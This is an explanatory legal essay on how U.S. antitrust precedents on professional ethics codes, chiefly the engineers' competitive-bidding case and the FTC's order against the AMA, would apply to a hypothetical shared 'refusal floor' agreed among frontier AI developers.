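# Antitrust limits on professional ethics codes and on shared refusal rules for AI models

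## What antitrust law forbids and what a shared refusal floor would be

Antitrust law, called competition law in many countries, protects buyers by keeping sellers competing with one another. It applies to price-fixing, its most familiar target, and also to agreements among competitors on rules of good conduct. Professional associations adopt ethics codes and enforce them on their members, and some of the rules in these codes limit how members compete. The two leading cases on such rules are American. In one, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. In the other, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, struck down some of the American Medical Association's ethics rules and allowed others.

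Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, could run into the same law. Each has its own policy on which requests its models decline. Several of them could agree on a refusal floor, a minimum set of requests that all their models would decline, whoever the customer is. Each participant could refuse more than the floor requires, but not less. The agreement might prevent serious harm, but it would also raise an antitrust concern because participants could no longer compete for customers by answering requests the floor covers.

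### Section 1 and section 5

Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, those words would ban much ordinary business. For example, two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other, as the FTC notes in its guide to the antitrust laws, yet partnerships are generally accepted as legal. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has therefore read section 1 to forbid only unreasonable restraints.

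Section 1 applies only to a contract, combination or conspiracy, each of which requires at least two parties. It therefore does not cover a developer that decides alone that its model will not write malicious software, however large that developer is. (Section 2 of the same act does cover single firms, but only those that monopolise a market or try to.) Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, illustrates the distinction with OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-minded rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Felstead argues that a bare promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which would create an agreement. His example concerns the race to build more capable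 models, but the distinction applies equally to refusals. A developer can publish its own refusal policy without making an agreement, but it no longer acts alone if it promises its rivals to keep to that policy.

Section 5 of the U.S. *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) bans "unfair methods of competition" and puts the FTC in charge of stopping them. According to the FTC's guide, it bans everything the Sherman Act bans, along with some other practices that harm competition. The procedure is milder than a criminal trial. The FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing at least thirty days later, and can then order the company to cease and desist. The company has sixty days to ask a federal appeals court to set the order aside.

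Developers probably could not avoid section 5 by adopting a floor through a nonprofit body. The California Dental Association, a nonprofit, tried this argument in defending its own ethics code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), holding that the FTC has authority over a nonprofit that gives its profit-seeking members substantial economic benefits. The association provided its member dentists with insurance, financing, lobbying and marketing. The AI industry has its own nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Whether the FTC could pursue the Forum itself would depend on what the Forum does for its members' businesses, because the Court left open the possibility that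 the FTC lacks authority over a purely educational nonprofit. The member companies would be subject to section 5 either way.

### How a court judges an agreement

The per se rule is the harshest treatment: a court condemns a type of agreement without asking about its effects or the reasons for it. Plain agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids fall under this rule. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018) that such restraints "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", and that typically only horizontal agreements, those between competitors, fall under the rule. A refusal floor is a horizontal agreement, so the developers could not rule out the per se rule at the start. If a court applied it, evidence that the floor had prevented an attack would be no defence.

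Agreements outside that small group get the rule of reason, a full inquiry that compares the harm an agreement does to competition with the benefits it brings to competition. The American Express opinion sets out three steps, which the parties in that case had accepted as the right framework:

1. The plaintiff must show that the restraint substantially harms competition in a way that hurts consumers. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof combines market power (the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output) with some evidence that the restraint does harm.
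2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive justification, a reason the law accepts because the restraint makes the market work better for buyers.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less restrictive alternative, another way to get the same benefit with less harm to competition.

Step one can be a serious obstacle, as the American Express case shows. American Express barred shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards. The United States and several states sued, and proved at a seven-week trial that the fees American Express charged shops had risen by an average of 0.09 percent of the purchase price between 2005 and 2010. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this was not enough. The majority reasoned that a card network serves shops and cardholders in the same transaction, so the plaintiffs had to show harm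 across both groups together. It also noted that the number of card transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013.

Someone who challenged a refusal floor would start from a better position than the plaintiffs in the American Express case. The American Express rules were vertical, meaning that they bound a company and the shops that dealt with it. Vertical restraints often do no harm unless the company has market power, which a court cannot assess without first defining the market. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted these rules with the horizontal agreements, made between competitors, in its earlier cases, including one about dentists who agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers. In those cases it had found harm to competition without precisely defining the market. A customer who could show that four developers had stopped selling a service some of them used to sell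 might not need to define the market precisely either.

The quick look is a shortened inquiry that falls between the per se rule and the full inquiry. It applies to restraints whose harm to competition is obvious from the rule itself. The plaintiff can skip the elaborate market study, and the defendant must justify the restraint at once. The California dentists' case concerns the limits of the quick look. The association had some 19,000 members, including about three-quarters of the dentists practising in the state. Its ethics code banned false or misleading advertising, and the FTC charged that the association also applied the ban to truthful advertising about discounts and quality. A federal appeals court took a quick look and ruled for the FTC, partly on the theory that limiting advertising about quality restricts the supply of information and so limits output.

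The U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside. It held that a court may take a quick look only if the harm to customers and markets would be clear to someone with "a rudimentary understanding of economics". The effect of the dentists' advertising rules was not that obvious. An ethics rule among competitors therefore does not automatically get a quick look. If a refusal floor did get one, the developers would have to justify it at the outset, whereas under the full inquiry their opponent would first have to prove harm.

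### Who can sue, and for what

Four kinds of plaintiff could bring a case. The U.S. *Clayton Act* (1914) provides for the threefold (treble) damages in the table.

| Plaintiff | What the plaintiff can seek |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Criminal penalties under section 1: fines of up to $100 million for a company, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for a person. Court orders to stop a violation. Treble damages when the United States is itself the injured party. |
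| FTC | A cease-and-desist order under section 5, and civil penalties if the company disobeys it. |
| State attorneys general | Treble damages on behalf of people who live in the state. Suits under the state's own antitrust law. |
| Private buyers and other injured businesses | Treble damages and a reasonable attorney's fee. A court order against a threatened loss. |

Prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges, and the prison terms they can bring, for intentional and clear violations such as price-fixing. An openly published safety rule is some way from that. Private suits are a more likely risk. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases, according to the FTC's guide to enforcement, although they cannot sue under section 5. A 2026 class action against AI developers is one such private suit. A company would have four years to file, and if it proved that an unlawful floor had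 cost it $2 million in lost business, it would recover $6 million plus its legal fees. A friendly administration does not remove this risk, because a state or a customer can sue even if the Justice Department and the FTC decline to.

### Refusing a request and slowing a model

Most of the 2026 debate about antitrust and AI safety concerns pacing agreements, in which developers agree to slow or limit the training or release of more capable models. A refusal floor instead limits what a model will do for a customer, and developers could sign either agreement without the other. Under a pacing agreement, a chemist who uses an AI model at work would wait longer for a better one, but her current model would still answer whatever its developer allows. A refusal floor would not delay the better model, but that model and its main competitors would decline some of her questions.

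Felstead describes a pacing agreement in which a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its rivals, and all of them halt development until adequate safeguards exist. He thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to make or sell less. That argument applies only partly to refusal floors, because a floor leaves every model on sale and removes only certain answers, whereas a pause withholds an entire product from every buyer. Those answers may be a trivial part of what most customers pay for, though a few customers may want nothing else.

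His list of ways developers might collaborate has separate entries for developmental pauses and standard-setting, and none for shared refusals. Shared refusals are most similar to standard-setting, but the standards he has in mind are technical ones for safety evaluations and model governance. These cover how a developer tests and manages a model, and a company can meet them and still sell what it likes. A refusal floor determines part of what the customer receives, so the comparison with standards helps the developers less than it might seem to.

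### Four developers and three floors

An invented market makes the questions easier to follow. Four frontier developers hold 35, 30, 20 and 10 percent of sales, and one outsider holds the remaining 5 percent. Economists summarise how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results:

35² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,650

The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five firms of equal size. The card networks' shares in the American Express opinion (45, 26.4, 23.3 and 5.3 percent) give about 3,293.

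The index describes the market before any agreement, and a floor would not change it, because no developers would merge. A floor would, however, limit the options of a customer whose request it covers. Under separate policies, a customer refused by the largest developer can try the other three, but under a floor all four would refuse, leaving only the outsider. A challenger might argue that for those requests the four behave like one seller with 95 percent of the market, which would put the index at 9,050. The developers would reply that they still compete on price, speed and quality for everything else. Both descriptions are accurate, and much depends on which requests the floor covers.

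The four developers are considering three versions:

- **Floor A** covers material that is illegal to produce, such as sexual images of children. There is no lawful trade here for an agreement to restrain.
- **Floor B** covers dangerous help that is often lawful to give, such as detailed work on pathogens or on breaking into computers. Some of the people who ask are vaccine researchers, or security firms testing a client's network with the client's permission.
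- **Floor C** covers lawful and contested uses: political persuasion, adult fiction, surveillance for governments, medical and legal advice. Many customers want these services, and a developer could reasonably hope to win business by offering what a more cautious rival declines.

The outsider has agreed to none of them. It might pick up the customers the others turn away, or have its own reasons to decline the same requests.

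A court, or a lawyer advising one of the four developers, would first ask whether the developers have agreed at all, because section 1 applies only to agreements. If they have, the next question is what kind of restraint the floor is. It could be an output restriction, a group boycott (an agreement between competitors to refuse to deal with a customer, supplier or rival) or something closer to a safety standard, and the answer largely determines how much the challenger has to prove. The third question is what reasons the developers have for the floor and which of those reasons the law will consider. The last is whether Congress, a state or anyone else with the authority to permit the floor has done so.

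## The engineers' case: why public safety did not excuse a ban on competitive bidding

Until the mid-1970s, an American profession could argue that section 1 did not apply to it because its members practised a learned calling rather than a trade. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), but added a footnote suggesting that some professional practices might be treated differently from those of other businesses. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), then defending its ethics code in court, relied heavily on the footnote and lost.

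### The lawyers' fee schedule

In 1971 a married couple, the Goldfarbs, agreed to buy a home in Fairfax County, Virginia. Their lender required title insurance, and to get it they needed a Virginia lawyer to check who owned the property. The first lawyer they approached quoted 1 percent of the property's value, exactly the minimum fee in the county bar association's published schedule. They wrote to 36 other lawyers. Nineteen replied. None offered to charge less, and several said they knew of no lawyer who would, so the couple sued.

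The county association was voluntary and had no formal power to enforce its fee schedule. The pressure to follow it came from the Virginia State Bar, a state agency that every lawyer in Virginia had to join. The State Bar had never formally disciplined anyone for charging less than a fee schedule, but its ethics committee had published an opinion saying that a lawyer who habitually did so would be presumed guilty of misconduct. All eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part held that this was price-fixing. Because the schedule fixed fees, the couple did not have to prove that it had raised them.

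The county association argued that Congress did not mean section 1 to cover the learned professions, because their aim is to serve the community rather than to make a profit. The Court answered that examining a title is a service and that exchanging a service for money is commerce. It also doubted that the fee schedule was wholly altruistic, pointing out that the State Bar's 1962 report on fees began by complaining that lawyers were committing economic suicide. Both bar organizations also claimed to be carrying out state policy. The Court rejected that defence because Virginia had not required the schedule. The state's highest court had told lawyers not to let such schedules control their fees.

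The Court qualified this in footnote 17. It wrote that treating professions as interchangeable with other businesses would be unrealistic, and that their public-service role might require courts to judge some practices differently, even ones that would be illegal in another business. It expressed no view on any situation except the one before it. Frontier developers are commercial companies rather than members of a licensed profession, so the footnote would presumably help them less than it could help lawyers or engineers.

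### What section 11(c) forbade

The engineers' society had about 69,000 members in the 1970s, including roughly 12,000 consulting engineers who worked for clients. Section 11(c) of its code of ethics, adopted in July 1964, forbade members to seek or submit proposals "on the basis of competitive bidding." The ban covered any spoken or written estimate, whether in dollars, days of work or a percentage of construction cost, that would let a client compare engineers on price before choosing one. If a client asked for a bid, the engineer had to try to persuade the client to change the procedure and, if that failed, withdraw.

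A client could therefore interview several engineers and compare their training, experience and reputation, but had to select one before any of them would discuss a fee. If the two could not then negotiate an agreement, the client dropped that engineer and started again with another, and so never had two competing prices to compare. Engineers could show clients the fee schedules that state engineering societies recommended, but the national society's ethics board considered competitive discounts from those schedules unethical.

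Judge John Lewis Smith's trial court opinion in *United States v. National Society of Professional Engineers* (1974) describes an episode that shows how the ban worked in practice. In 1970 the Department of Defense planned to test a "two envelope" procedure in two construction districts. Firms would submit a technical proposal in one envelope and a non-binding price in another. Officials would rank the technical proposals first, and only then open the prices to see whether they justified changing the order. The society and allied architecture and engineering societies called the procedure unethical and urged their members not to take part as the department intended. The department could not obtain any price proposals. The society opposed the procedure even though putting technical quality first might have met much of its concern about cheap work.

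In the second episode, the airport authority in Huntington, West Virginia, wanted to extend its runway. In 1971 it chose a firm by the traditional method, found the firm's $500,000 fee excessive, and then asked five well-qualified firms for prices. Three did so. An official of the society sent telegrams to all five urging them to withdraw any price they had submitted, and one firm did. The authority gave the job to a firm that had offered a maximum fee of $300,000. The society then held a hearing into the firms' conduct. Afterward, the ethics committee of its West Virginia branch recommended telling three of the firms that they had violated section 11(c). Smith's findings do not establish whether the cheaper firm's work was worse.

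The society never expelled or disciplined anyone for bidding, and argued that it had never enforced the ban. But Smith found that it had policed the ban through letters, pamphlets and pressure on clients, and that members cared a great deal about whether their colleagues considered them ethical. Developers therefore could not assume that shared minimum rules for refusals would escape section 1 just because they carried no penalties.

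### The society's defence and the lower courts

The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts but argued that the ban was reasonable because competitive bidding was bad for the public. It said, in part, that designing an economical structure takes more testing and calculation than designing a wasteful one, so an engineer who has won a job by charging very little has a reason to skimp on the design.

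The sums involved make this plausible. Engineering fees came to about 5 percent of construction costs, while the engineer's decisions directly determined 50 to 80 percent of them. On a $10 million bridge, the fee would be $500,000 and the engineer's choices would determine $5 million to $8 million of the cost. Cutting the fee by a fifth would save $100,000. If the cheaper design raised the costs under the engineer's control by just 2 percent, the client would pay an extra $100,000 to $160,000, which would cancel or exceed the saving. The society also argued that clients who took bids usually hired the lowest bidder regardless of skill, which endangered public health and safety.

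Smith made no finding on whether any of this was true. He held that section 11(c) was price-fixing and illegal under the per se rule, so its purpose did not matter. In his view, competitors break that rule when they tamper with the way the market sets prices, even if they do not agree on a particular price. The society also pointed to 16 states that banned fee bidding by engineers, but Smith replied that no state had commanded or supervised the society's national code.

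The Supreme Court then decided the lawyers' case and told Smith to reconsider his ruling in light of it. The society dropped its claims that learned professions were exempt and that state law protected it, and now argued that footnote 17 entitled its code to the rule of reason. Smith rejected this argument in his second ruling, *United States v. National Society of Professional Engineers* (1975). He read the footnote as protecting genuine self-regulation, such as membership requirements and standards of conduct, and saw no reason to treat price-fixing differently because a profession had written it into an ethics code. He added that the lawyers had also warned of cheap but faulty work when they defended their fee schedule, without success.

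A federal appeals court agreed with Smith in 1977, calling the ban "illegal without regard to claimed or possible benefits." The Supreme Court then had to decide only whether Smith should have examined the evidence that bidding endangered the public before he rejected the defence.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

In April 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* that the trial judge had been right not to decide whether competitive bidding would endanger the public. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the Court's opinion that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument in favour of a restraint. A court asks only whether the agreement promotes competition or suppresses it.

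He illustrated this with an English case from 1711, *Mitchel v. Reynolds*. A baker had sold his shop and promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise deprived local customers of a possible second baker, but without it few people would pay much for a bakery whose owner could reopen next door. The court upheld the promise because it was limited and made businesses easier to sell. Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate sale or joint project.

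The argument against the engineers then ran in four steps:

1. **The rule suppresses price comparison.** Section 11(c) did not set fees, but it stopped every client from comparing them before choosing an engineer. It applied to simple and complicated projects, and to inexperienced and sophisticated clients. Stevens needed "no elaborate industry analysis" to see the harm in that.
2. **The defence depends on the same harm.** Bidding was supposed to be dangerous because it drove fees down until engineers cut corners. The ban could prevent this only by keeping fees higher than bidding would. If it had no effect on fees, it would not protect anyone, so the society's explanation of how the rule worked also confirmed that it restrained competition.
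3. **Congress has already decided whether competition is good.** The Sherman Act rests on a judgement that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. Stevens included safety among the things that improve when buyers are free to choose between offers.
4. **A court therefore cannot hear the defence, even if it is true of engineering.** Stevens allowed that competition might occasionally have bad results, but held that "the statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad." An industry that considers itself an exception has to ask Congress for one, as farm cooperatives and insurers had successfully done.

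The last step is the harshest, because the society lost without a chance to prove its facts. Stevens accepted that an inexpensive item may be inferior and that competition may lead some suppliers to sell a defective product, but he objected to letting sellers act on that view together. The ban imposed the society's opinion of the costs and benefits of competition on the whole market, and Stevens wrote that defending it by pointing to the danger of competition was "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

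He was also concerned about how far a safety exception would extend. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made. He wrote that excusing restraints on the sale of dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute."

The society also argued, more narrowly, that the ban affected only the timing of competition, because clients could still bargain over the fee after choosing an engineer. Stevens replied that a negotiation between one buyer and one seller is not the same as competition between sellers. The client could reject a fee, but could learn what another engineer would charge only by starting over with that engineer.

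Lawyers still describe the ruling in different ways. In *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article in NSPE's own magazine, two lawyers write that the Court applied the per se rule. Both lower courts did. Stevens described the ban in much the same terms as he used for per se violations, but he then asked whether the society could justify it under the rule of reason, and he never called it illegal per se in his own words. In the California dentists' case of 1999, the Court grouped the engineers' case with those from which the quick look developed. The argument that competition itself is dangerous fails under either approach, so the difference matters to frontier developers only if they have another defence, which a court would hear under a quick look but not under the per se rule.

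### How far the reasoning reaches a refusal floor

Developers could easily make the same argument as the engineers. Floor B, for example, covers dangerous but often lawful help with pathogens or computer intrusion. The four developers might say that under separate policies, a customer refused by one of them tries the next, which tempts each developer to loosen its rules to win the business. The floor would remove that temptation, but only by preventing all four from winning customers by answering. Like the engineers, the developers would be describing a loss of competition when they explained the rule's benefit.

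They could instead argue that the answers are dangerous in themselves, whatever the state of competition. This argument fits Floor B better than the engineers' rule, because nobody claimed that a price quotation could hurt anyone directly. But the defective cars and drugs on Stevens's list are also dangerous in themselves, and he did not think courts should respond by letting their makers restrain competition.

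Section 11(c) concerned price, whereas a refusal floor limits what developers sell and leaves them free to undercut one another. Stevens relied on earlier cases that condemned interference with the way markets set prices. A 2026 law-firm note attributes to the engineers' opinion a sentence that calls restrictions on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of restraints of trade. The phrase is not in the opinion, and the sentence appears to come from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. An argument that a refusal floor is an output restriction will therefore need authority beyond the engineers' case.

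The engineers' case suggests that a challenger might not need to show that the participants dominate the market. According to Smith, the society's members made up only 17 percent of the country's registered engineers, although other engineering societies had similar rules.

### Ethics rules that could survive

Stevens did not condemn ethics codes as such. He repeated the view from the lawyers' case that competition in professional services may differ from competition elsewhere, and added, "Ethical norms may serve to regulate and promote this competition". Such norms can pass the rule of reason. He gave professional deception as a proper subject for an ethics rule. A rule against deceptively low bids could strengthen competition, because clients can compare bids better when they can trust them. The society had gone much further and banned all bids because some might deceive. The appeals court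 had told the society it could ask for a change to the court order if it wanted a rule aimed only at deceptive bids.

By the same reasoning, developers would face less antitrust risk if they agreed to describe their refusal policies accurately. A hospital or a security firm could then compare models before buying one, and each developer could still decide what its model declines. A refusal floor instead makes the participants' policies the same for the requests it covers.

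In a footnote, Stevens also wrote that courts had upheld some marketing restraints related to a product's safety if they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public, or itself, from harm or liability. The requirement of no anticompetitive effect limits how much this helps developers. The footnote also refers to a seller's own purpose, which suggests one company controlling how others market its product rather than several competitors agreeing on what none of them will sell. The footnote would be most useful to developers if they could show that the floor took no legitimate business away from anyone. That is much easier for Floor A, which covers illegal material, than for Floor B or Floor C.

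### The injunction and the separate opinions

Smith had ordered the society to end the ban and to state that it did not consider competitive bidding unethical. The appeals court removed the compulsory statement as more intrusive than necessary. The rest of the order still went beyond section 11(c), because the society could no longer state, or even imply, in its official opinions, policies and guidelines that bidding was unethical.

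The society objected that this violated its First Amendment rights to free speech and association. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Stevens wrote that an order against price-fixing also limits what business people may say to one another about prices, and that a court that has found a violation may do more than forbid its exact repetition. The test was whether the order was a reasonable way to eliminate the consequences of the illegal conduct. Smith's findings help explain why an opinion could matter. The ban had worked largely through members' concern for their reputations, so an official statement that bidding was unethical might have had much the same effect as the deleted rule.

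The order followed a proven violation and did not stop the society from lobbying. The society had worried that it could no longer oppose the repeal of laws that favoured its method of selection, but Stevens found no such prohibition in the order, and the government agreed that members could still try to influence public officials. Frontier developers could likewise campaign together for a law requiring certain refusals. But if a court had already found their shared refusal rules unlawful, it might also bar their industry body from declaring that responsible developers refuse the same requests.

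All eight justices who took part agreed that the society had broken the law (Justice William Brennan did not participate), but only five joined the part of the opinion that rejects the safety defence (Stevens, Stewart, White, Marshall and Powell). Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on the speech restriction because he thought the First Amendment protected the society's right to publish its view that bidding was unethical.

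Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, accepted the injunction but would have decided the case on a narrower ground. Even if courts could consider benefits other than competition, he wrote, section 11(c) was far too broad. If the concern was that engineers would bid before they understood a project, a client could give several engineers full information before asking each for a price, but the rule forbade that too. It forced clients to approach engineers one at a time, which made it more expensive to find out prices, and it was not designed to prevent uninformed bids.

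Blackmun's wider concern was that some worthwhile professional rules reduce competition. For example, a medical association's minimum standards for certification may reduce the number of doctors who enter the field. He doubted that the majority's approach left "enough elbowroom" for such rules.

A court following Blackmun's approach would be more receptive to a refusal floor, but the floor would still have to fit the danger. Floor B applies to every customer, so it turns away vaccine researchers as well as would-be poisoners. Section 11(c) had a similar defect because it treated experienced government buyers like first-time clients. Developers could narrow Floor B by allowing each developer to serve customers whose identity and purpose it had checked, but the rule would then no longer be a refusal floor in the strict sense.

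### What engineers could still do

The trial court entered its final judgment on August 3, 1978. The society deleted section 11(c) and removed the reference to competitive bidding from the surrounding section. The engineer A. O. Quinn (1980) complained in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that some government agencies were citing the case as if it required them to take bids for all professional services. He was right that it did not, as Stevens had written that the Sherman Act "does not require competitive bidding". A client may decide that quality matters more than a low price, and an engineer may independently refuse to quote a fee before she understands the job. Antitrust law allows both choices, but the society broke the law by making that choice for all its members and their clients.

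A buyer can also make it a general policy to choose engineers without price competition. The Brooks Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to select architects and engineers on their qualifications, by a method similar to the one NSPE had tried to preserve. According to Smith, the act resulted from lobbying by a joint committee of architecture and engineering societies that included NSPE. NSPE then cited the act in court as evidence that its ban was reasonable. Stevens rejected this argument in a footnote. He wrote that Congress had not exempted engineers from the antitrust laws, and that one buyer's decision not to seek lower prices through competition does not authorise sellers to impose the same decision on every other buyer.

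Congress had thus given the engineers a rule that they could not lawfully impose themselves, but only for federal projects. At the time, the federal government spent about $140 million a year on architects' and engineers' fees, roughly 3 percent of the $4.7 billion national total. State and local governments could adopt similar rules for their own projects, and Quinn noted that the ruling left existing state laws on the matter untouched. Private clients could still ask for bids.

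The society later went to court to enforce the Brooks Act, which Congress had amended in 1988. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NSPE Files Lawsuit to Protect Qualifications-Based Selection* reports that this time the society sued the United States, accusing federal agencies of ignoring the amended act when they bought surveying and mapping services. It asked the court to make agencies choose by qualifications.

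## The doctors' case: which AMA ethics rules the FTC struck down and which it allowed

The engineers lost both their ban on competitive bidding and the right to call bidding unethical. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, lost a similar case before the FTC in 1979 but kept part of its code. The FTC ordered it to drop its general limits on advertising and on doctors' business arrangements. The same order allowed it to keep enforcing rules against deceptive claims and against pressure on vulnerable patients.

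### Rules on advertising, pay and ownership

American doctors hardly advertised when the FTC filed its complaint in December 1975. Time's *Antitrust Three by the FTC* opens with an invented advertisement for an appendix operation at 15 percent off the regular $149.95. Readers had never seen an advertisement like it, and the FTC was objecting to that absence.

Most states had laws against professional advertising, and the medical profession had its own rules. The AMA's *Principles of Medical Ethics*, ten short sections that its House of Delegates approved in 1957, barred doctors from soliciting patients. The AMA's Judicial Council published interpretations, and the FTC's case centred on the 1971 edition. Howard Shapiro, who argued for the FTC before the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Medical Association et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), said the rules had banned almost all advertising.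 A doctor could use little more than a card, an office sign or an official directory.

Other rules governed what the AMA called contract practice, in which a doctor works for a hospital or health plan on agreed terms instead of charging patients for each service. In the 1971 edition, the AMA objected to such a contract if the pay was inadequate compared with usual local fees, or if patients lost a reasonable choice of doctor where other competent doctors were available. The AMA also restricted non-doctors' role in owning or managing a medical business.

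The stated purpose of the contract rules was to protect medical judgement. The 1957 principles warned doctors against terms of work that might interfere with it or make care worse. But the pay rule also protected fees. If doctors in a town usually charged $20 for a visit, a health plan might offer one of them $15 in return for a steady supply of patients. The doctor might accept, and the plan could charge its members less, but the rule gave other doctors grounds to call the contract unethical. The rule on patient choice was a problem for "closed panel" plans, which send their members only to doctors under contract. The FTC found that the contract rules had the purpose and effect of restraining competition from group health plans and hospitals.

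The AMA could less easily defend its contract-practice rules than its advertising rules as products of a time when professions thought themselves exempt from antitrust law. In 1943 the Supreme Court had upheld the AMA's criminal conviction for obstructing a prepaid health plan in Washington. Havighurst, in *Antitrust Enforcement in the Medical Services Industry*, called that case the one great antitrust victory in health care before 1975. When Justice Stevens suggested at the 1982 argument that contract practice had always been subject to antitrust law, the AMA's lawyer, Newton Minow, agreed, but a few minutes later he said lawyers could differ on the point.

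### How local societies applied the rules

The AMA argued that its code only advised the roughly 1,900 state and local societies, which it said were independent. Judge Bonsal (1980) described a closer connection in *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, the federal appeals court ruling on the FTC's order. A New Haven doctor had to join the local society to join the Connecticut society, and doctors had to belong to a state society to join the AMA. The local society included 71 percent of New Haven's doctors, the state society 82 percent of Connecticut's, and the AMA 52.6 percent of the country's.

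The AMA said its last formal action on advertising was in 1955 and ended in the doctor's favour. The doctor, Ben Landess, was the medical director of a group practice that treated members of the Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York, a prepaid plan that advertised to the public. The state and county medical societies thought he had broken the rule against soliciting patients. The AMA's Judicial Council disagreed, partly because he had no role in preparing or distributing the advertisements. By that reasoning, the Council might have ruled against a doctor who had helped write an honest advertisement for the plan.

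The second, more recent incident followed an April 1976 statement that the AMA presented as a more permissive policy on advertising. Shapiro told the justices that even after this statement, one of the Connecticut societies warned an ophthalmologist who had benefited from some newspaper publicity. The Maryland society's ethics guide, which drew on AMA standards, still condemned advertising.

Bonsal saw the violation as the joint action of the AMA and the local societies for a common purpose, and he did not think it mattered whether the AMA could give the societies orders. The AMA had expected the societies to enforce its limits and had advised them on how to do so, and individual doctors could be expected to comply to avoid discrediting themselves. An AI industry body that published a recommended list of refusals could face the same argument.

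The FTC pursued at least one local society separately. In *Broward County Medical Association* (1982), it settled its complaint against a Florida society whose roughly 1,500 members made up a substantial majority of the county's doctors.

### What the order banned and what it left alone

Ernest Barnes, the FTC's administrative judge, ruled against the AMA in November 1978. According to the Harvard Crimson (1978), he believed the profession had adopted its advertising policy to prevent quackery, but that the policy had become a way of protecting doctors' profits. By Minow's account, the AMA then faced a two-year ban on any pronouncement about advertising and would have needed the FTC's permission after that. Minow told the FTC that Hippocrates would have needed its approval to write his oath.

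The five commissioners upheld the finding of illegality in October 1979 but wrote a less severe order. They rejected the AMA's argument that the best way to stop deception was "to proscribe practically the full spectrum of advertising and solicitation activities" (quoted in a later FTC history of its health-care cases). But they thought the AMA had a "valuable and unique role" in policing deceptive advertising and oppressive solicitation, and at the AMA's request they added an exception for such policing. The table shows the order after the appeals court amended it in 1980.

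| Subject | What the AMA had to stop | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Restricting how doctors, or organisations they work with, advertise services, facilities or prices | Enforce reasonable guidelines against claims it reasonably believes would be false or deceptive, including claims without evidence |
| Soliciting patients | Enforcing a general ban | Enforce reasonable guidelines on uninvited, in-person approaches to patients whose circumstances make them vulnerable to undue influence |
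| Pay under contract | Restricting, or advising on the ethics of, what a health organisation pays a doctor | Review the fee practices of individual doctors |
| Choice of doctor | Using ethical statements to hold back plans that limit the choice | The order lists no exception |
| Ownership and management | Using ethical statements to hold back organisations in which non-doctors take part | The order lists no exception |

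The order also gave doctors accused of breaking the rules the AMA kept a right to reasonable notice, a hearing and written findings. For ten years, the AMA had to give every new member a copy of the order. If a state or local society engaged in the banned practices, the AMA had to expel it for a year.

Two of the appeals court's changes gave the AMA more freedom. The FTC had allowed guidelines only against claims that "would be false or deceptive", so the AMA risked a penalty whenever it misjudged a claim. The court inserted "respondent reasonably believes" (the respondent was the AMA). Minow's example of a dangerous advertisement was a doctor's boast that he had cured his last 25 patients. The boast could be true but still mislead, because it doesn't mention how sick those patients were. Under the amended order, the AMA could act against such a boast if it had good grounds to think it deceptive,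 even if the FTC later disagreed.

The other change protected peer review, in which doctors examine whether a colleague's fees are reasonable. The AMA feared that the ban on interfering with doctors' pay would cover this. In a 1994 letter, the FTC said it had never challenged a medical society's fee-review programme.

### Lessons for someone drafting a rule

A footnote in Bonsal's opinion repeats some guidance from the FTC. An advertisement that only gives the price of a routine, standardised service rarely needs further ethical limits. Where a limit is justified, it should be reasonably related to preventing deception. Bans on broad categories of claims, or on all advertising in a particular medium, are "highly suspect". A rule against doctors advertising on the radio would therefore probably be struck down, while a rule against advertising cure rates without supporting evidence would have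 a good chance of being upheld, because it bans only the claims that cause the harm.

AI developers could fairly safely adopt a rule of the kind the FTC allowed, such as an agreement not to advertise a model as suitable for medical diagnosis unless tests support the claim. A refusal floor is harder to fit into the exceptions because it limits the service itself, not just claims about it. The AMA's permitted rules also protect patients choosing a doctor, whereas Floor B, on pathogens and computer intrusion, would mainly protect people who are not the developers' customers. The AMA order neither condemns nor approves a rule with that purpose.

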